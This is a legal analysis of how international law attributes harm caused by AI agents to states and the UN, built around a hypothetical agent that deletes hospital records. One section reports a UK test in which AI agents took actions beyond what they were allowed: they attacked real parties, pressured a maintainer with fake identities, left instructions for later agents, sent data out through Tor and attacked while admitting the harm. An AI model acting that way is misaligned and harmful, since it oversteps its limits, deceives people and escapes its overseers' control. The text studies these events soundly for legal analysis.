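Pacholska relies mainly on the International Court of Justice's broad 1949 definition of an agent, which ends with "any person through whom it acts". She accepts that the court had human beings in mind but sees nothing in the wording that rules out objects. However, the word "person" looks like an obstacle. A more general objection, made on Verfassungsblog, is that she shows the proposal is useful but doesn't find a basis for it in the law of responsibility. Gaeta objects that even the most autonomous weapon is a tool of the people who use it, so there is no gap for a new kind of agent to fill.

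Pacholska's proposal has one technical advantage over Boutin's use of Article 8. Under Article 7 of the 2001 text, an organ's official acts remain the state's even when the organ exceeds its authority. Gaeta points out that this rule does not extend to those who fall under Article 8. The agent in the hospital's case exceeded its order, so Boutin's fallback might fail there. Pacholska's analogy with organs would probably make Article 7 apply, although she leaves the details of applying it to machines for further research.

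Other scholars have doubted that the state is responsible. J.-G. Castel and Matthew Castel, cited by Pacholska, argued in 2016 that a state is not responsible for a fully autonomous machine unless the state has direct and effective control over the machine's conduct. Jaemin Lee, discussed on Verfassungsblog, considers the matter unsettled until we know what kind of thing AI is. Lee thinks that if AI systems outgrow human control to the point of needing legal personality, it would be problematic to hold an owner responsible for actions the owner neither knew of nor controlled.

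The difficulty with both views is that they focus on the state's control over the machine. Article 8 applies that sort of test to private persons, but Article 4 contains no such test for soldiers. What a soldier does on duty is the state's act even if no superior was watching, and that includes deploying an agent. Even Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, wrote in 2015 that one could assign responsibility to the state using them "relatively easily". Lee's doubt has more force for a system that no state official launched, or one that kept running long after its crew had ended the task. Verfassungsblog concedes that such a case may arise, and would then rely on the state's duty to prevent harm.

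### Which decision counts in the hospital's case

State A's crew switched the agent on and let it work, which is closest to Boutin's air defence scenario. Small changes in the facts would move the case into one of the others:

| Approach | Facts it assumes | Human decision it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Boutin, direct control | A crew member checked and approved each command | Approving the deletion |
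| Boutin, runs alone once activated | The crew started the agent and left it to work | Deploying the agent and setting its limits |
| Boutin, grey area | A crew member approved commands too fast to read them | Adopting and deploying the agent |
| Boutin, beyond human control | The agent had evolved in ways nobody could steer | None; Article 8 applies to the agent itself |
| Gaeta | Soldiers used the agent for an army task | Running the mapping operation, with all that the agent did in it |
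| Pacholska, existing law | A commander chose to use the agent | Using this agent for this task |
| Pacholska, proposal | The agent could rewrite its own rules | None; the agent's own act counts as the state's |
| Castel and Castel | Nobody directly controlled the agent | None; the state does not answer |

These differences matter when the unit is on loan to the UN. State A's army bought the agent before it lent the unit, the crew ran the agent during the loan, and a UN commander ordered the mapping. If the decisive act is adopting the agent, it belongs to State A's procurement officers, who were not lent to the UN. If it is running the operation, it belongs to the lent crew, and the UN may answer for it. On Pacholska's reading of existing law, much depends on whether the UN commander chose the agent by ordering the unit to use it, or asked only for a map and left the choice of tool to the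 unit's officers.

In her air defence scenario, Boutin looks for the people who set the system's limits, but here the integrator set the network permissions. State A's officers accepted those permissions when they put the agent to work, so a court would still find a decision by an organ of State A. However, the more the hospital's argument rests on how wide the permissions were, the more it concerns the conduct of the integrator, a company.

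### Intention and foreseeable effects

Once a court has settled on an act, such as the crew's decision to run the agent, State A will reply that nobody meant to touch a hospital. Whether that is a defence depends on the obligation in question. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, examines that question for Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, the rule against force between states. He treats causation as separate from attribution. Where the rule that the state allegedly broke requires causation, it determines which effects of the state's conduct count against the state. Boutin's concern about who could really influence the outcome fits better under causation than under attribution.

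Most writers hold that a state must use force intentionally to breach Article 2(4). Buchan distinguishes three versions of this view, which require that the state intended to hit the particular target, to use force against the particular state, or at least to use force against someone. State A would not be in breach under any of them, because its unit set out only to map a network. Buchan gives an example very similar to the hospital's case, in which a surveillance operation accidentally wipes critical data. If the test is intent to use force against a particular state, that operation is not a breach.

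Buchan rejects all three versions, partly because of how states have reacted to mistakes. In 1999, American aircraft using an outdated map bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and China called this a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". This is weak evidence because, as Buchan admits, China did not expressly invoke the rule on force. Recent statements on cyber operations support him better. Australia and New Zealand count effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union also refers to expected effects. The United States, however, listed intent as one of several factors in 2012, though Buchan does not read this as making intent a requirement.

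Buchan would limit responsibility by causation rather than intention. A state would be responsible only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct and a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen harm of that kind. The first condition is easy to show here, because the deletion would not have happened without the mapping. The second means, for example, that a state that flies a surveillance drone into a forecast storm is responsible for the damage if the drone crashes abroad, but not if freak weather brings the drone down despite a good forecast.

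This test can be strict for AI systems. Buchan argues that if a state launches software without being reasonably confident about which targets it can engage, almost everything the software does is foreseeable. He applies this to software that a state programs to copy data secretly but that deletes data instead to meet its perceived objectives. A state that isn't reasonably confident how such software will behave should not launch it, and should answer for the results if it does.

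The developer in the hospital's case had seen similar intrusions in its own tests. If State A had the results, or if any sensible army would have asked for them, the deletion was foreseeable. If the developer kept them secret and State A's own thorough tests found nothing, State A has a decent argument that the deletion was unforeseeable. Buchan argues that this standard differs from negligence, because a state that took every reasonable precaution can still answer for harm it should have expected. But in several of his examples, the harm is unexpected because the state tested well, so the two standards will often lead to the same result.

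The deletion may also not have been "force" at all. Buchan accepts that deleting data can qualify, but only if the effects are serious enough. Patients' deaths caused by the lost records would make a much stronger case than a €2 million bill. If the deletion was not force, the hospital's state would have to rely on another rule, such as the one protecting its sovereignty, and the role of intention under that rule would be a separate question.

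### What the UN talks on autonomous weapons have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. In its 2022 report, which Pacholska quotes, their group of experts wrote that every internationally wrongful act of a state, including one that may involve such weapons, "entails international responsibility of that state". The group added that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with the law of armed conflict.

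This gives a state little room to argue that a weapon's autonomy puts it outside the law. But the first sentence largely repeats Article 1 of the 2001 text. It applies once a state has committed a wrongful act, so it does not help a court identify that act when software took the decisive step. Boutin, Gaeta and Pacholska could all accept it, and so could Castel and Castel.

Progress since then has been mostly procedural. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026. On 4 September the experts adopted their final report by consensus. A UN transcript records that they agreed on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether it would be binding. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks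 on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the parties to the treaty failed in November to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding text. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the talks will continue until 2028.

Two texts from outside these talks apply more broadly. A document from a 2024 summit on military AI, quoted by Verfassungsblog, states that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". In December 2024 the UN General Assembly stated that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. An agent that maps computer networks is not obviously a weapon, so the General Assembly's statement covers the hospital's case more clearly than anything the weapons experts have agreed.

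## Whether a state body or a contractor with public powers ran the agent

Once a court has identified a human act, such as the crew's decision to run the agent on a live network, it has to ask which body those people acted for. Article 4 of the 2001 text treats the conduct of a state's organs as the state's own. Article 5 extends this to outsiders, usually companies, that the law has given public powers. In very rare cases, a court will also treat a private group as an organ because it depends completely on the state.

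### State organs

Article 4 requires that the person or body be part of the state's structure and have acted in an official capacity. Chen and colleagues stress that function and rank make no difference. A junior analyst at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is as much a part of the state as a general at US Cyber Command.

It is usually simple to prove that a body or person is part of the state. The proof can be the statute that created the body, its line in the budget or a soldier's service record. A state cannot avoid attribution by leaving a body off its official lists, because the International Law Commission's commentary treats a body that in truth acts as a state organ as one, whatever national law calls it.

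A state is not responsible for what its officials do purely for themselves, because the rule covers only acts done in an official capacity. If a crew member used State A's agent at night to rob a bank for his own gain, the robbery would not be State A's act. Task logs, duty rosters and account records would help a court tell official use from private use.

The claimant does not have to prove that anyone higher up controlled the particular act, because tests of control exist to connect a state with outsiders, who mostly act for themselves, and an army unit is part of the state. This matters in practice because a hospital is unlikely to obtain an army's internal orders. If State A had never lent its unit to the UN, the hospital could simply have shown that soldiers on duty ran the agent, and State A could not have replied that headquarters knew nothing of the mapping.

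### Companies with public powers

Chen and colleagues divide Article 5 into three requirements, all of which a claimant must meet. The state's law must have given the company public authority, the act must be an exercise of that authority, and the company must have acted in that capacity rather than for its own purposes. A statute, an executive order or, on their reading, a contract can grant the authority. Their examples are a cybersecurity firm hired by a government for national cyber defence and an internet provider required by law to carry out surveillance.

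Article 5 does not require the state to control the act either, and the Commission's commentary applies it even to a company that exercises its public powers at its own discretion. Whether the state owns shares in the company also matters little. Since no statute gives powers to software, the company always holds them, and a court would ask whether it exercised them by running the agent.

Many companies with public powers also do ordinary business, which Article 5 does not cover. In the commentary's example, a railway company with police powers acts for the state when it uses those powers, but not when it sells tickets. In Jan de Nul v. Egypt, a 2008 investment arbitration, the tribunal accepted that the Suez Canal Authority held public powers. It still declined to attribute the authority's conduct to Egypt under Article 5, because the authority had dealt with two dredging companies as any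 customer would. Chen and colleagues wrongly cite the award as a case of attribution under that article.

### Visas, guards and targets

International law has no settled definition of governmental authority. The commentary suggests looking at the content of the powers, how the state conferred them, what they are for, and how far the company answers to the government for their use. Chen and colleagues rely on the older distinction between what a state does as a sovereign and what it does commercially, and admit that the line is not always clear. A rough test is whether a private customer could have hired the company to do the same thing.

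Suppose a company's AI agent screens visa applicants for a state. If regulations let the company reject people itself, a rejection is the state's act under Article 5. The Commission gives the example of airlines with delegated powers over immigration control. If the agent only scores applicants and a consular officer decides, a refusal is the state's act under Article 4, even if the officer follows the score every time. Booking appointments and collecting fees are closer to selling railway tickets, which the Commission treats as outside Article 5.

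Attribution is harder to decide when the agent discards applications it classes as incomplete, so that no officer sees them. The company has no power to refuse anyone, yet those applicants get no visa. A court might decide that the ministry had, in substance, handed over part of the decision. The applicants would probably have a stronger argument if they relied on the ministry's own failure to check what the agent was discarding, because a ministry is a state organ.

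Whether a guard exercises governmental authority depends on the guard's powers. Any landowner can pay someone to watch cameras and lock doors, so an agent that does this at a ministry's car park exercises no governmental authority. The Commission's example of a private firm that does exercise it is one whose prison guards have powers of detention and discipline. If regulations put a company in charge of a detention centre and the company's agent decides when the cells open, Article 5 probably applies.

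Choosing whom to attack in a war is clearly governmental, but a company that proposes targets usually has not been granted the authority to do it. If its software produces a list and officers approve each entry, the company has no legal power to order an attack. The case for applying Article 5 would be much stronger if the army had authorised the company's employees to run the agent and send targets straight to a missile battery. In both cases soldiers fire the missiles, so the attack is the state's act under Article 4. Article 5 would matter only for what the company did alone, such as its handling of surveillance data.

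### Complete dependence

The International Court of Justice set the test for treating a private group as a state organ in Nicaragua v. United States (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government. The court asked whether the contras were so dependent on the United States, and so fully controlled by it, that the law should treat them as a US organ. It found the evidence insufficient.

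In 2007 the court applied the same test to the Bosnian Serb army, which had taken the men from Potočari. Bosnia argued that the army was in effect an organ of Serbia, which had paid some of the army's officers. The court disagreed, partly because the Bosnian Serb leaders had differed with Belgrade over strategy, which suggested they had some real independence.

To show that a group depends completely on a state, a claimant needs evidence about their whole relationship: who paid the group, who appointed its leaders, who planned its operations, and whether it ever acted independently. Few groups will meet this test. But if one does, the claimant no longer has to prove that the state controlled each act, because the law treats the group like any other state organ.

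Chen and colleagues imagine a state that forms an emergency team from government bodies and a private cybersecurity company and keeps full authority over the team. They think the team could count as a state organ. The government bodies are already organs, but the company's status is more doubtful. It presumably has other customers and can leave when the contract ends, so it seems at least as independent as the Bosnian Serb leaders were.

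Chen and colleagues describe a completely dependent group as a "mere instrument" of the state, a phrase that fits an AI agent rather well. But the court developed the test of complete dependence for people who could have been acting for themselves. With an AI agent, a court can look directly at the soldiers who run it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, had AI agents attempt a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of the runs agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives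 a matching figure for Mythos 5, which took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and used several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Another agent left instructions in public messages on GitHub, the site that hosts such projects, and later agents found and used them. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving through the Tor anonymity network, and it stopped all the runs within an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

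AISI's conduct is straightforward to attribute to the state. AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A part of a ministry is a state organ, and testing models is AISI's official work. AISI also set the task, deliberately allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Article 4 does not require proof of that much involvement, but a claimant would point to these decisions as the human acts involved. The agents went beyond the scope AISI had intended, so the rule on acts beyond authority is also relevant.

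Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. These findings matter for safety but not for attribution, which legally depends on what AISI did.

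Breach is much more doubtful, because another state would have to name an international obligation that the United Kingdom broke. The rules most likely to cover a cyber operation mostly depend on its effects or on whether it coerced a government. They are hard to apply here, where a volunteer rejected some code. The United Kingdom also takes a narrow view of the law. Jeremy Wright, then its Attorney General, said in 2018 that international law has no rule protecting sovereignty in cyberspace separate from the ban on intervention. Several other governments disagree. GitHub confirmed that the agents violated its terms of service, but that breaches a private contract rather than international law.

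AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. These statements would help a claimant relying on a duty of care, but the claimant would still have to show that the United Kingdom owed one.

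### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir. Boutin writes that Maven began as a Department of Defense project that used machine learning to analyse drone footage.

Nobody disputes that the strike took place or that many children died. Most of the detail comes from press accounts of an internal Pentagon investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN, reports that the investigation began in March and that its staff interviewed service members involved in the strike. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that members of Congress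 called for the findings in July. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, citing officials involved in the review. According to Erfan's summary of it in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. President Trump had publicly blamed Iran. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

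Claude's role is the least certain part, and nobody has shown publicly that it helped to select the school. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Maven ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Of these facts, only whether American forces fired the missiles matters for attribution. If they did, Article 4 makes the strike an act of the United States, because soldiers on duty carried it out. Whether Maven proposed the target and which model it ran make no difference. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French account of the Bloomberg report, calls Palantir's AI the origin of the strike in its headline, but its summary lists heavy use of Maven as only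 one of several contributing causes. Neither version would give the United States a defence on attribution.

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians and requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. The reported failings are evidence of a breach if officers relied on old images and a software recommendation when they could have checked further. On Pacholska's view of mistakes, which Gaeta disputes, the case would depend on whether it was reasonable to trust Maven and the images.

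Boutin's work suggests that the United States may also have committed a breach before the war, in how the Pentagon adopted Maven. She argues that an army's purchase of an AI system is itself an act of the state, and that the army must test what it buys and ask the seller for the information it needs. "Wilful blindness is not an excuse", she writes. A claim about the adoption of Maven could succeed or fail separately from a claim about the strike. One obstacle is that Boutin relies partly on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review new weapons and which the United States has not ratified.

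### Why supplying a model does not make the supplier an organ

Anthropic supplied a model for the British test, and Palantir supplied Maven, but neither company became a state organ by doing so. Neither is part of a ministry, and an ordinary supply contract gives a company no public power. Both companies also have other customers and pursue their own interests. Anthropic, for instance, published its own analysis of the British incident.

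Supplying a ministry is not enough to make a firm a state organ. If it were, a firm that sold the ministry laptops would be one too, and the state would have to answer for every mistake a developer made while training a model for the general market.

Boutin cites Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, who argued in 2019 that companies supplying AI systems for government decisions should count as state actors under the US Constitution, which would make it easier to hold them to constitutional standards. The proposal matters less for state responsibility under international law, because an official's use of the system is already an act of the state.

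The position changes when the company runs the agent itself. In the hospital's case, the integrator sold a product and set its permissions, so Articles 4 and 5 do not attribute the integrator's conduct to State A. If a State A regulation had authorised the integrator to conduct cyber operations for the army, and the integrator's employees had launched the mapping, Article 5 would attribute the mapping to State A, even if the employees had chosen the time and method. Without that authorisation, the hospital would have to prove that State A instructed, directed or controlled the employees in carrying out the mapping.

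## Agents and crews lent to another command

The crew that ran the agent belongs to State A's army, so the mapping would normally count as State A's act, but State A had lent the crew to the UN. A loan sometimes shifts responsibility to the borrower and sometimes leaves lender and borrower both responsible. The result depends on who borrowed the crew, how much power the lender kept over it, and which of them the court treats as its owner to begin with.

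### Loans between states

Article 6 of the 2001 text covers an organ that one state places at another state's disposal. The borrower alone answers for what the organ does, provided the organ is exercising the borrower's governmental authority. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, the organ must act with the borrower's consent, for the borrower's purposes and alongside the borrower's institutions. The borrower must also have exclusive direction and control, so Article 6 does not apply if the organ is acting on instructions from the state that lent it.

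A medical team that works under another country's orders during an epidemic could meet these conditions. So could a judge lent to another state, whose rulings are acts of the state where the judge sits, even if the lending state still pays the salary. In the Chevreau arbitration of 1931, France brought a claim against Britain because a British consul in Persia had lost some papers while temporarily in charge of the French consulate. The arbitrator held that Britain was not responsible for the consul's negligence in that role.

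Most military cooperation falls outside Article 6. When a state sends troops to help defend an ally, they usually remain under the sending state's authority, and that state answers for their conduct. Similarly, when Swiss police exercised customs and immigration powers in Liechtenstein under a treaty, the European Commission of Human Rights treated their work as an exercise of Swiss authority because only Swiss law governed them. If an organ acts on the joint instructions of two states, its conduct is attributable to both.

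If State A had lent its unit to State B instead of the UN, and State B's commander had ordered the mapping, State A could avoid responsibility only by showing that State B's control was exclusive. The example of the judge's salary suggests that some ties to the lender are compatible with exclusive control. The power to suspend the agent is harder to reconcile with it, because State A could use that power to stop State B's operation halfway through, so State A would probably still answer for its crew.

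### Loans to the UN

The 2011 text has two rules for organs lent to an international organisation. If a state hands an organ over completely, which the Commission calls full secondment, Article 6 treats it as the organisation's own, and only the organisation answers for its conduct. Article 7 covers an organ that still acts to some extent for the state that lent it. The Commission's commentary gives peacekeepers as the example, because their home states keep disciplinary powers and criminal jurisdiction over them. Under Article 7, peacekeepers' conduct is the UN's if the UN had effective control over it.

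The Commission reads "organ" in Article 7 broadly, to include contractors and others whose conduct is attributable to the state. An engineer from the integrator who travelled with State A's crew and worked on State A's instructions could therefore also be on loan to the UN. The 2001 rule on loans between states is narrower and excludes private experts who never had the status of an organ.

The choice between the two articles matters most when there is little evidence, because it sets the presumption about who answers, as Ryngaert and Spijkers noted of Dutchbat. Suppose the hospital can show that the UN commander ordered a map of the militia's network, but nobody can show that either the UN or State A controlled the deletion. The deletion is then the UN's act if the unit had become a UN organ, and State A's if it had remained an organ of State A. Since the UN can usually claim immunity in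 national courts, the presumption may decide whether the hospital has anyone to sue.

The UN has long claimed peacekeepers as its own. Its Legal Counsel wrote in 2004 that a peacekeeping force is a subsidiary organ of the UN, so the force's acts are in principle attributable to the UN. The UN had acted on this view after its operation in the Congo by making compensation agreements with Belgium, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg and Switzerland. The UN Secretariat later said there were "a number of reasons, notably political" for the practice.

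The Commission understood why the UN insists on exclusive command, since operations run badly when contingents answer to two commanders. But it wanted attribution to depend on how command worked in practice, which had sometimes been very different from the official chain of command. A UN inquiry into attacks on peacekeepers in Somalia found that several contingents persistently sought orders from home before carrying out those of the force commander. In April 1994, the commander of the Belgian contingent in Rwanda abandoned a camp in Kigali where refugees were sheltering. A Brussels court held in 2010 that he had decided to do so under Belgium's authority, not the UN's.

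The UN and the Commission are closer in practice than in their statements of principle. The Secretary-General accepted that, in joint operations without a formal agreement on command, responsibility depends on each side's degree of effective control. A 2008 report on Kosovo likewise limited the UN's responsibility to the extent of its "effective operational control". The UN's simpler rule does help victims, provided the UN pays, because a hospital that knows only that a UN mission damaged its server would not need to find out who gave which orders.

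The agreement between lender and borrower does not determine who is responsible either. Under the UN's model agreement, the UN is liable to outsiders and can recover money from the lending state if the state's personnel were grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct. The Commission regards this as a way to divide the cost between the two. The agreement cannot take away the hospital's claim against whichever of them is responsible under the general rules.

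### Kosovo and Iraq

In Behrami and Saramati (2007), the European Court of Human Rights attributed conduct to the UN on a much looser test. According to the court's *Annual Report 2007*, one complaint was that French troops in KFOR, the NATO-led force in Kosovo, had failed to mark or defuse unexploded cluster bombs in their area. The bombs killed one child and injured another. Another applicant complained about his detention and lack of access to a court. The court declared the complaints inadmissible because it held that the conduct was in principle the UN's, and the European Convention on Human Rights does not bind the UN.

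The court decided the matter by asking whether the UN Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" and delegated only operational command. It accepted that NATO's operational command was effective, but still considered that KFOR was exercising powers the Security Council had lawfully delegated. It took the same approach in other cases that year, including one about the international High Representative in Bosnia.

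The Commission objected that ultimate control "hardly implies a role in the act in question". The objection is strong, and AI agents make it stronger. A court that asked who had ultimate authority over the mapping would select the Security Council, which set up the mission but did not know about the agent. The court would disregard State A's crew, who started the agent and watched it work.

In Al-Jedda (2011), the European Court of Human Rights attributed British soldiers' detention of Al-Jedda in Iraq to the United Kingdom. The soldiers belonged to a multinational force authorised by the Security Council, but only British forces controlled the Basrah facility where they held him. The House of Lords had held in 2007 that the British forces could not realistically be described as under the UN's effective command. The European court held that the Security Council had "neither effective control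 nor ultimate authority and control" over the foreign troops.

In Al-Jedda, the court did not have to choose between Behrami's test of ultimate authority and control and the test of effective control, because the UN met neither. The ruling therefore did not settle whether the Behrami test survives, though people sometimes treat it as the end of that test. Nollkaemper (2011), in *Dual attribution*, points to another passage, where the court wrote that the Security Council's authorisation had not made the soldiers' acts attributable to the UN or, "more importantly", stopped them being attributable to the states that sent the soldiers. Marko Milanović, another international lawyer, read this as an admission that both could answer for the same act. Nollkaemper is less sure, because the court had also relied on ultimate authority. It is hard to see how two bodies could both have ultimate control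 over an act, although they could both have effective control.

The hospital would still cite Al-Jedda against State A, especially if only State A's soldiers had access to the machines running the agent. State A would reply that a UN commander had ordered the mapping, whereas the British soldiers were not acting under UN command when they detained Al-Jedda.

### Organic command and dual attribution

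In the Mustafić case, the Netherlands argued that a UN force under UN command is a UN organ, so Article 6 applied and Dutchbat's conduct was always attributable to the UN alone. The Dutch Supreme Court, the Hoge Raad (2013), rejected the argument because the Netherlands had kept organic command over its soldiers, including the power to punish them. The Commission wrote Article 7 for partial loans of this kind.

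Organic command thus determined which article applied, but it did not show that the Netherlands controlled any particular act. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) later held that organic command was insufficient for attribution. Article 7 therefore applies to State A's crew despite the UN's command, but to win, the hospital must prove more than State A's power to court-martial the crew.

The Netherlands also argued that international law does not allow a court to attribute the same conduct to both a state and an organisation. The Hoge Raad disagreed. The Commission had written that dual attribution may be rare but "cannot be excluded", and Article 48 of the 2011 text allows claims against each body responsible for the same wrongful act. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the UN had control. Opinio Juris pointed out that the court departed on this issue from an advisory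 opinion it had received in May 2013.

The court added that a state can have effective control without overriding the UN's chain of command or exercising operational command independently. The District Court had applied a stricter test in 2008, when it asked whether Dutch orders had overridden the UN's. If State A's defence ministry had helped to direct the mapping alongside the UN commander, the hospital would not need to find an order that contradicted the commander's.

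Nollkaemper, who had advised the claimants' lawyers, read the appeal judgment that the Hoge Raad upheld as relying on a combination of legal and factual control. The Netherlands had the legal power to discipline and withdraw its soldiers, and it was so involved in the evacuation that they would in fact have carried out its orders. Nollkaemper thought it important that the court required both kinds of control. A lending state can always send its troops an order, so if the ability to intervene were enough by itself, the state would answer for everything they did.

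Luigi Condorelli, whom Nollkaemper cites, would accept that result. He argued in the 1990s that every act of a peacekeeper is attributable to both the UN and the home state, because peacekeepers remain under national authority throughout and exercise the public power of both. Nollkaemper thinks this argument has considerable merit in theory but finds little support for it in practice.

Nollkaemper also doubted the Court of Appeal's statement that dual attribution was "generally accepted". Scholars and the Commission had recognised the possibility, but its legal basis was unclear. The Commission's test is factual control over specific conduct, and Nollkaemper asked when two bodies could both have such control at the same time. The Hoge Raad accepted dual attribution two years later but did not fully answer his question, because it did not decide whether the UN had control.

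Dual control is probably easiest to find in joint decisions. Suppose the UN commander had to choose each network for the agent to enter, and an officer reporting to State A's ministry had to approve each choice. If both had agreed to an entry into the hospital's server, both would control it. Dual control is much harder to find when the commander sets a broad task and the lender only has a right to object.

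A court must also decide which legal system's attribution rule to apply. The claimants in the Dutch cases wanted the courts to decide attribution under Bosnian law, which makes an employer liable for damage that employees cause in the course of their work. The Court of Appeal used international law for attribution and mainly Bosnian law for wrongfulness. Boutin (2012), in *Responsibility of the Netherlands for the acts of Dutchbat*, thought the court could have justified this split more clearly. The best reason she found was that the Netherlands had changed its troops' status by transferring authority over them. If a court applied the same reasoning to State A's crew, the loan would prevent the hospital from using the simpler argument that employers are liable for their employees.

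### Command powers over an AI agent

The division between operational and organic command has a fairly close counterpart in AI deployments. Whoever sets an agent's task has something like operational command. The supplier or owner usually keeps powers resembling organic command: possession of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds), the ability to update the model, control of its safeguards, and the right to withdraw it.

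| Power over troops | Closest power over an agent | Who has it in the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Giving operational orders | Setting the task | The UN commander |
| Carrying out orders on the ground | Running the agent and watching its work | State A's crew |
| Preparing and equipping troops | Training the model; choosing tools and permissions | The developer; the integrator |
| Disciplining troops | Updating the model and its safeguards | The developer, though State A disciplines the crew |
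| Withdrawing troops | Suspending the agent or cutting off access | State A; the developer |

Whether the comparison holds depends on the actual arrangement, because the supplier does not always control the safeguards. In the British test in July 2026, for example, the government's institute had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. A court would have to ask who could change each setting on the day of the harm.

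A UN legal opinion on peacekeepers and the treaty on trade in endangered species suggests how to use the table. The UN's lawyers concluded that the states that sent the troops had to enforce the treaty because they had kept criminal jurisdiction over their soldiers. The Commission draws the more general lesson, in the United Nations text of its commentary, that attribution is linked to the control a state has "in the relevant respect".

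The hospital should therefore direct each complaint to whoever held the relevant power, because asking who commanded the agent in general would not separate the complaints. It should look to the UN if it complains that someone ordered the mapping without adequate limits, to State A if it complains that nobody punished a reckless crew member, and to whoever issued the update if it complains that the update was faulty.

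### Changing the facts

On the original facts, the UN commander set the task, State A's crew ran the agent, and State A never used its power to suspend it. If the court treats the crew as a UN organ, as the Dutch Supreme Court did with Dutchbat in 2019, State A does not answer for the deletion. If the court treats the crew as an organ of State A, State A answers for the deletion unless the UN had effective control over it. That would be hard to show, because the commander asked for a map of a militia's network and said nothing about a hospital.

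Now suppose State A's ministry messaged the crew during the mapping and told them to search neighbouring networks too, and the agent reached the hospital during that wider search. State A would probably answer for the harm under either presumption, because it directed the part of the operation in which the harm occurred. The UN might also answer if its commander had approved the wider search.

Suppose instead that army engineers in State A's capital installed a faulty update while the crew was serving with the UN. State A never lent those engineers, so the rules on loans do not apply, and their act is attributed to State A under Article 4 of the 2001 text. The power to update the agent is only one of the powers State A retained, but using it is State A's own conduct. The hospital would still have to show that the update led to the deletion and that installing it breached an obligation.

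If State A transferred the crew to the UN's employment, handed over the administrator passwords and gave up the right to suspend the agent, the loan would look like full secondment, and only the UN would answer for the mapping. State A would still be responsible for anything wrongful it had done before the transfer, such as hiding faults it knew the agent had, if it owed a duty to disclose them.

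Finally, State A might lend the software without a crew, and UN staff might run it. Article 7 would not apply, because it covers organs on loan and software is equipment. Pacholska's proposal to treat fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state might change this, but it is not existing law. The UN staff would be acting for the UN under Article 6 of the 2011 text, much as if they were driving a borrowed truck. State A would not answer for their conduct merely because it had kept a remote off switch.

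### Where the comparison fails

The rules on lent organs are used to attribute conduct to one of two bodies, both of which can bear international responsibility. The Commission points out that control has a different function here than it has for rebels or other private groups. A court considers control over a private group to decide whether the group's conduct is attributable to a state at all, whereas a lent army unit's conduct is already known to be attributable to the lender or the borrower, and the court considers control to decide between them.

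This starting point does not apply to a developer, because a developer is not a state. Even if it has kept the weights, the safeguards and the power to cut off access, which is a great deal of organic command, the hospital could sue it only under national law. The developer's powers also mean that State A has less organic command than it appears to have. State A can punish a soldier who ignores a warning on a screen, but it may be unable to correct a model that runs on the developer's servers.

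The right of withdrawal also differs, because suspending an agent may take seconds, while bringing a battalion home in the middle of a war is slow and dangerous. This strengthens the argument that whoever could suspend the agent could have prevented the harm. It also makes Nollkaemper's worry more serious, because a developer or lending state able to suspend every deployment would have at least theoretical power over everything its agents did, including tasks it knew nothing about.

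The greatest difference between lent agents and lent crews is in training. Military discipline influences soldiers through the threat of punishment, but they still decide what to do. A model's training shapes how it responds to every later instruction, whoever gives it. If State A's agent deleted the records because its training had rewarded finishing a task by any available means, the people who trained it had more influence over the deletion than any officer has over a crew's actions through the power to discipline it.

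Under the existing test, training a model does not establish control over everything it does, because the test requires control over the specific act. Training is general, like the Dutch defence minister's instruction to avoid casualties, which the Supreme Court found too broad to establish control. The Netherlands had also remained in charge of preparing its troops, but that did not make their conduct before the city fell attributable to the Netherlands.

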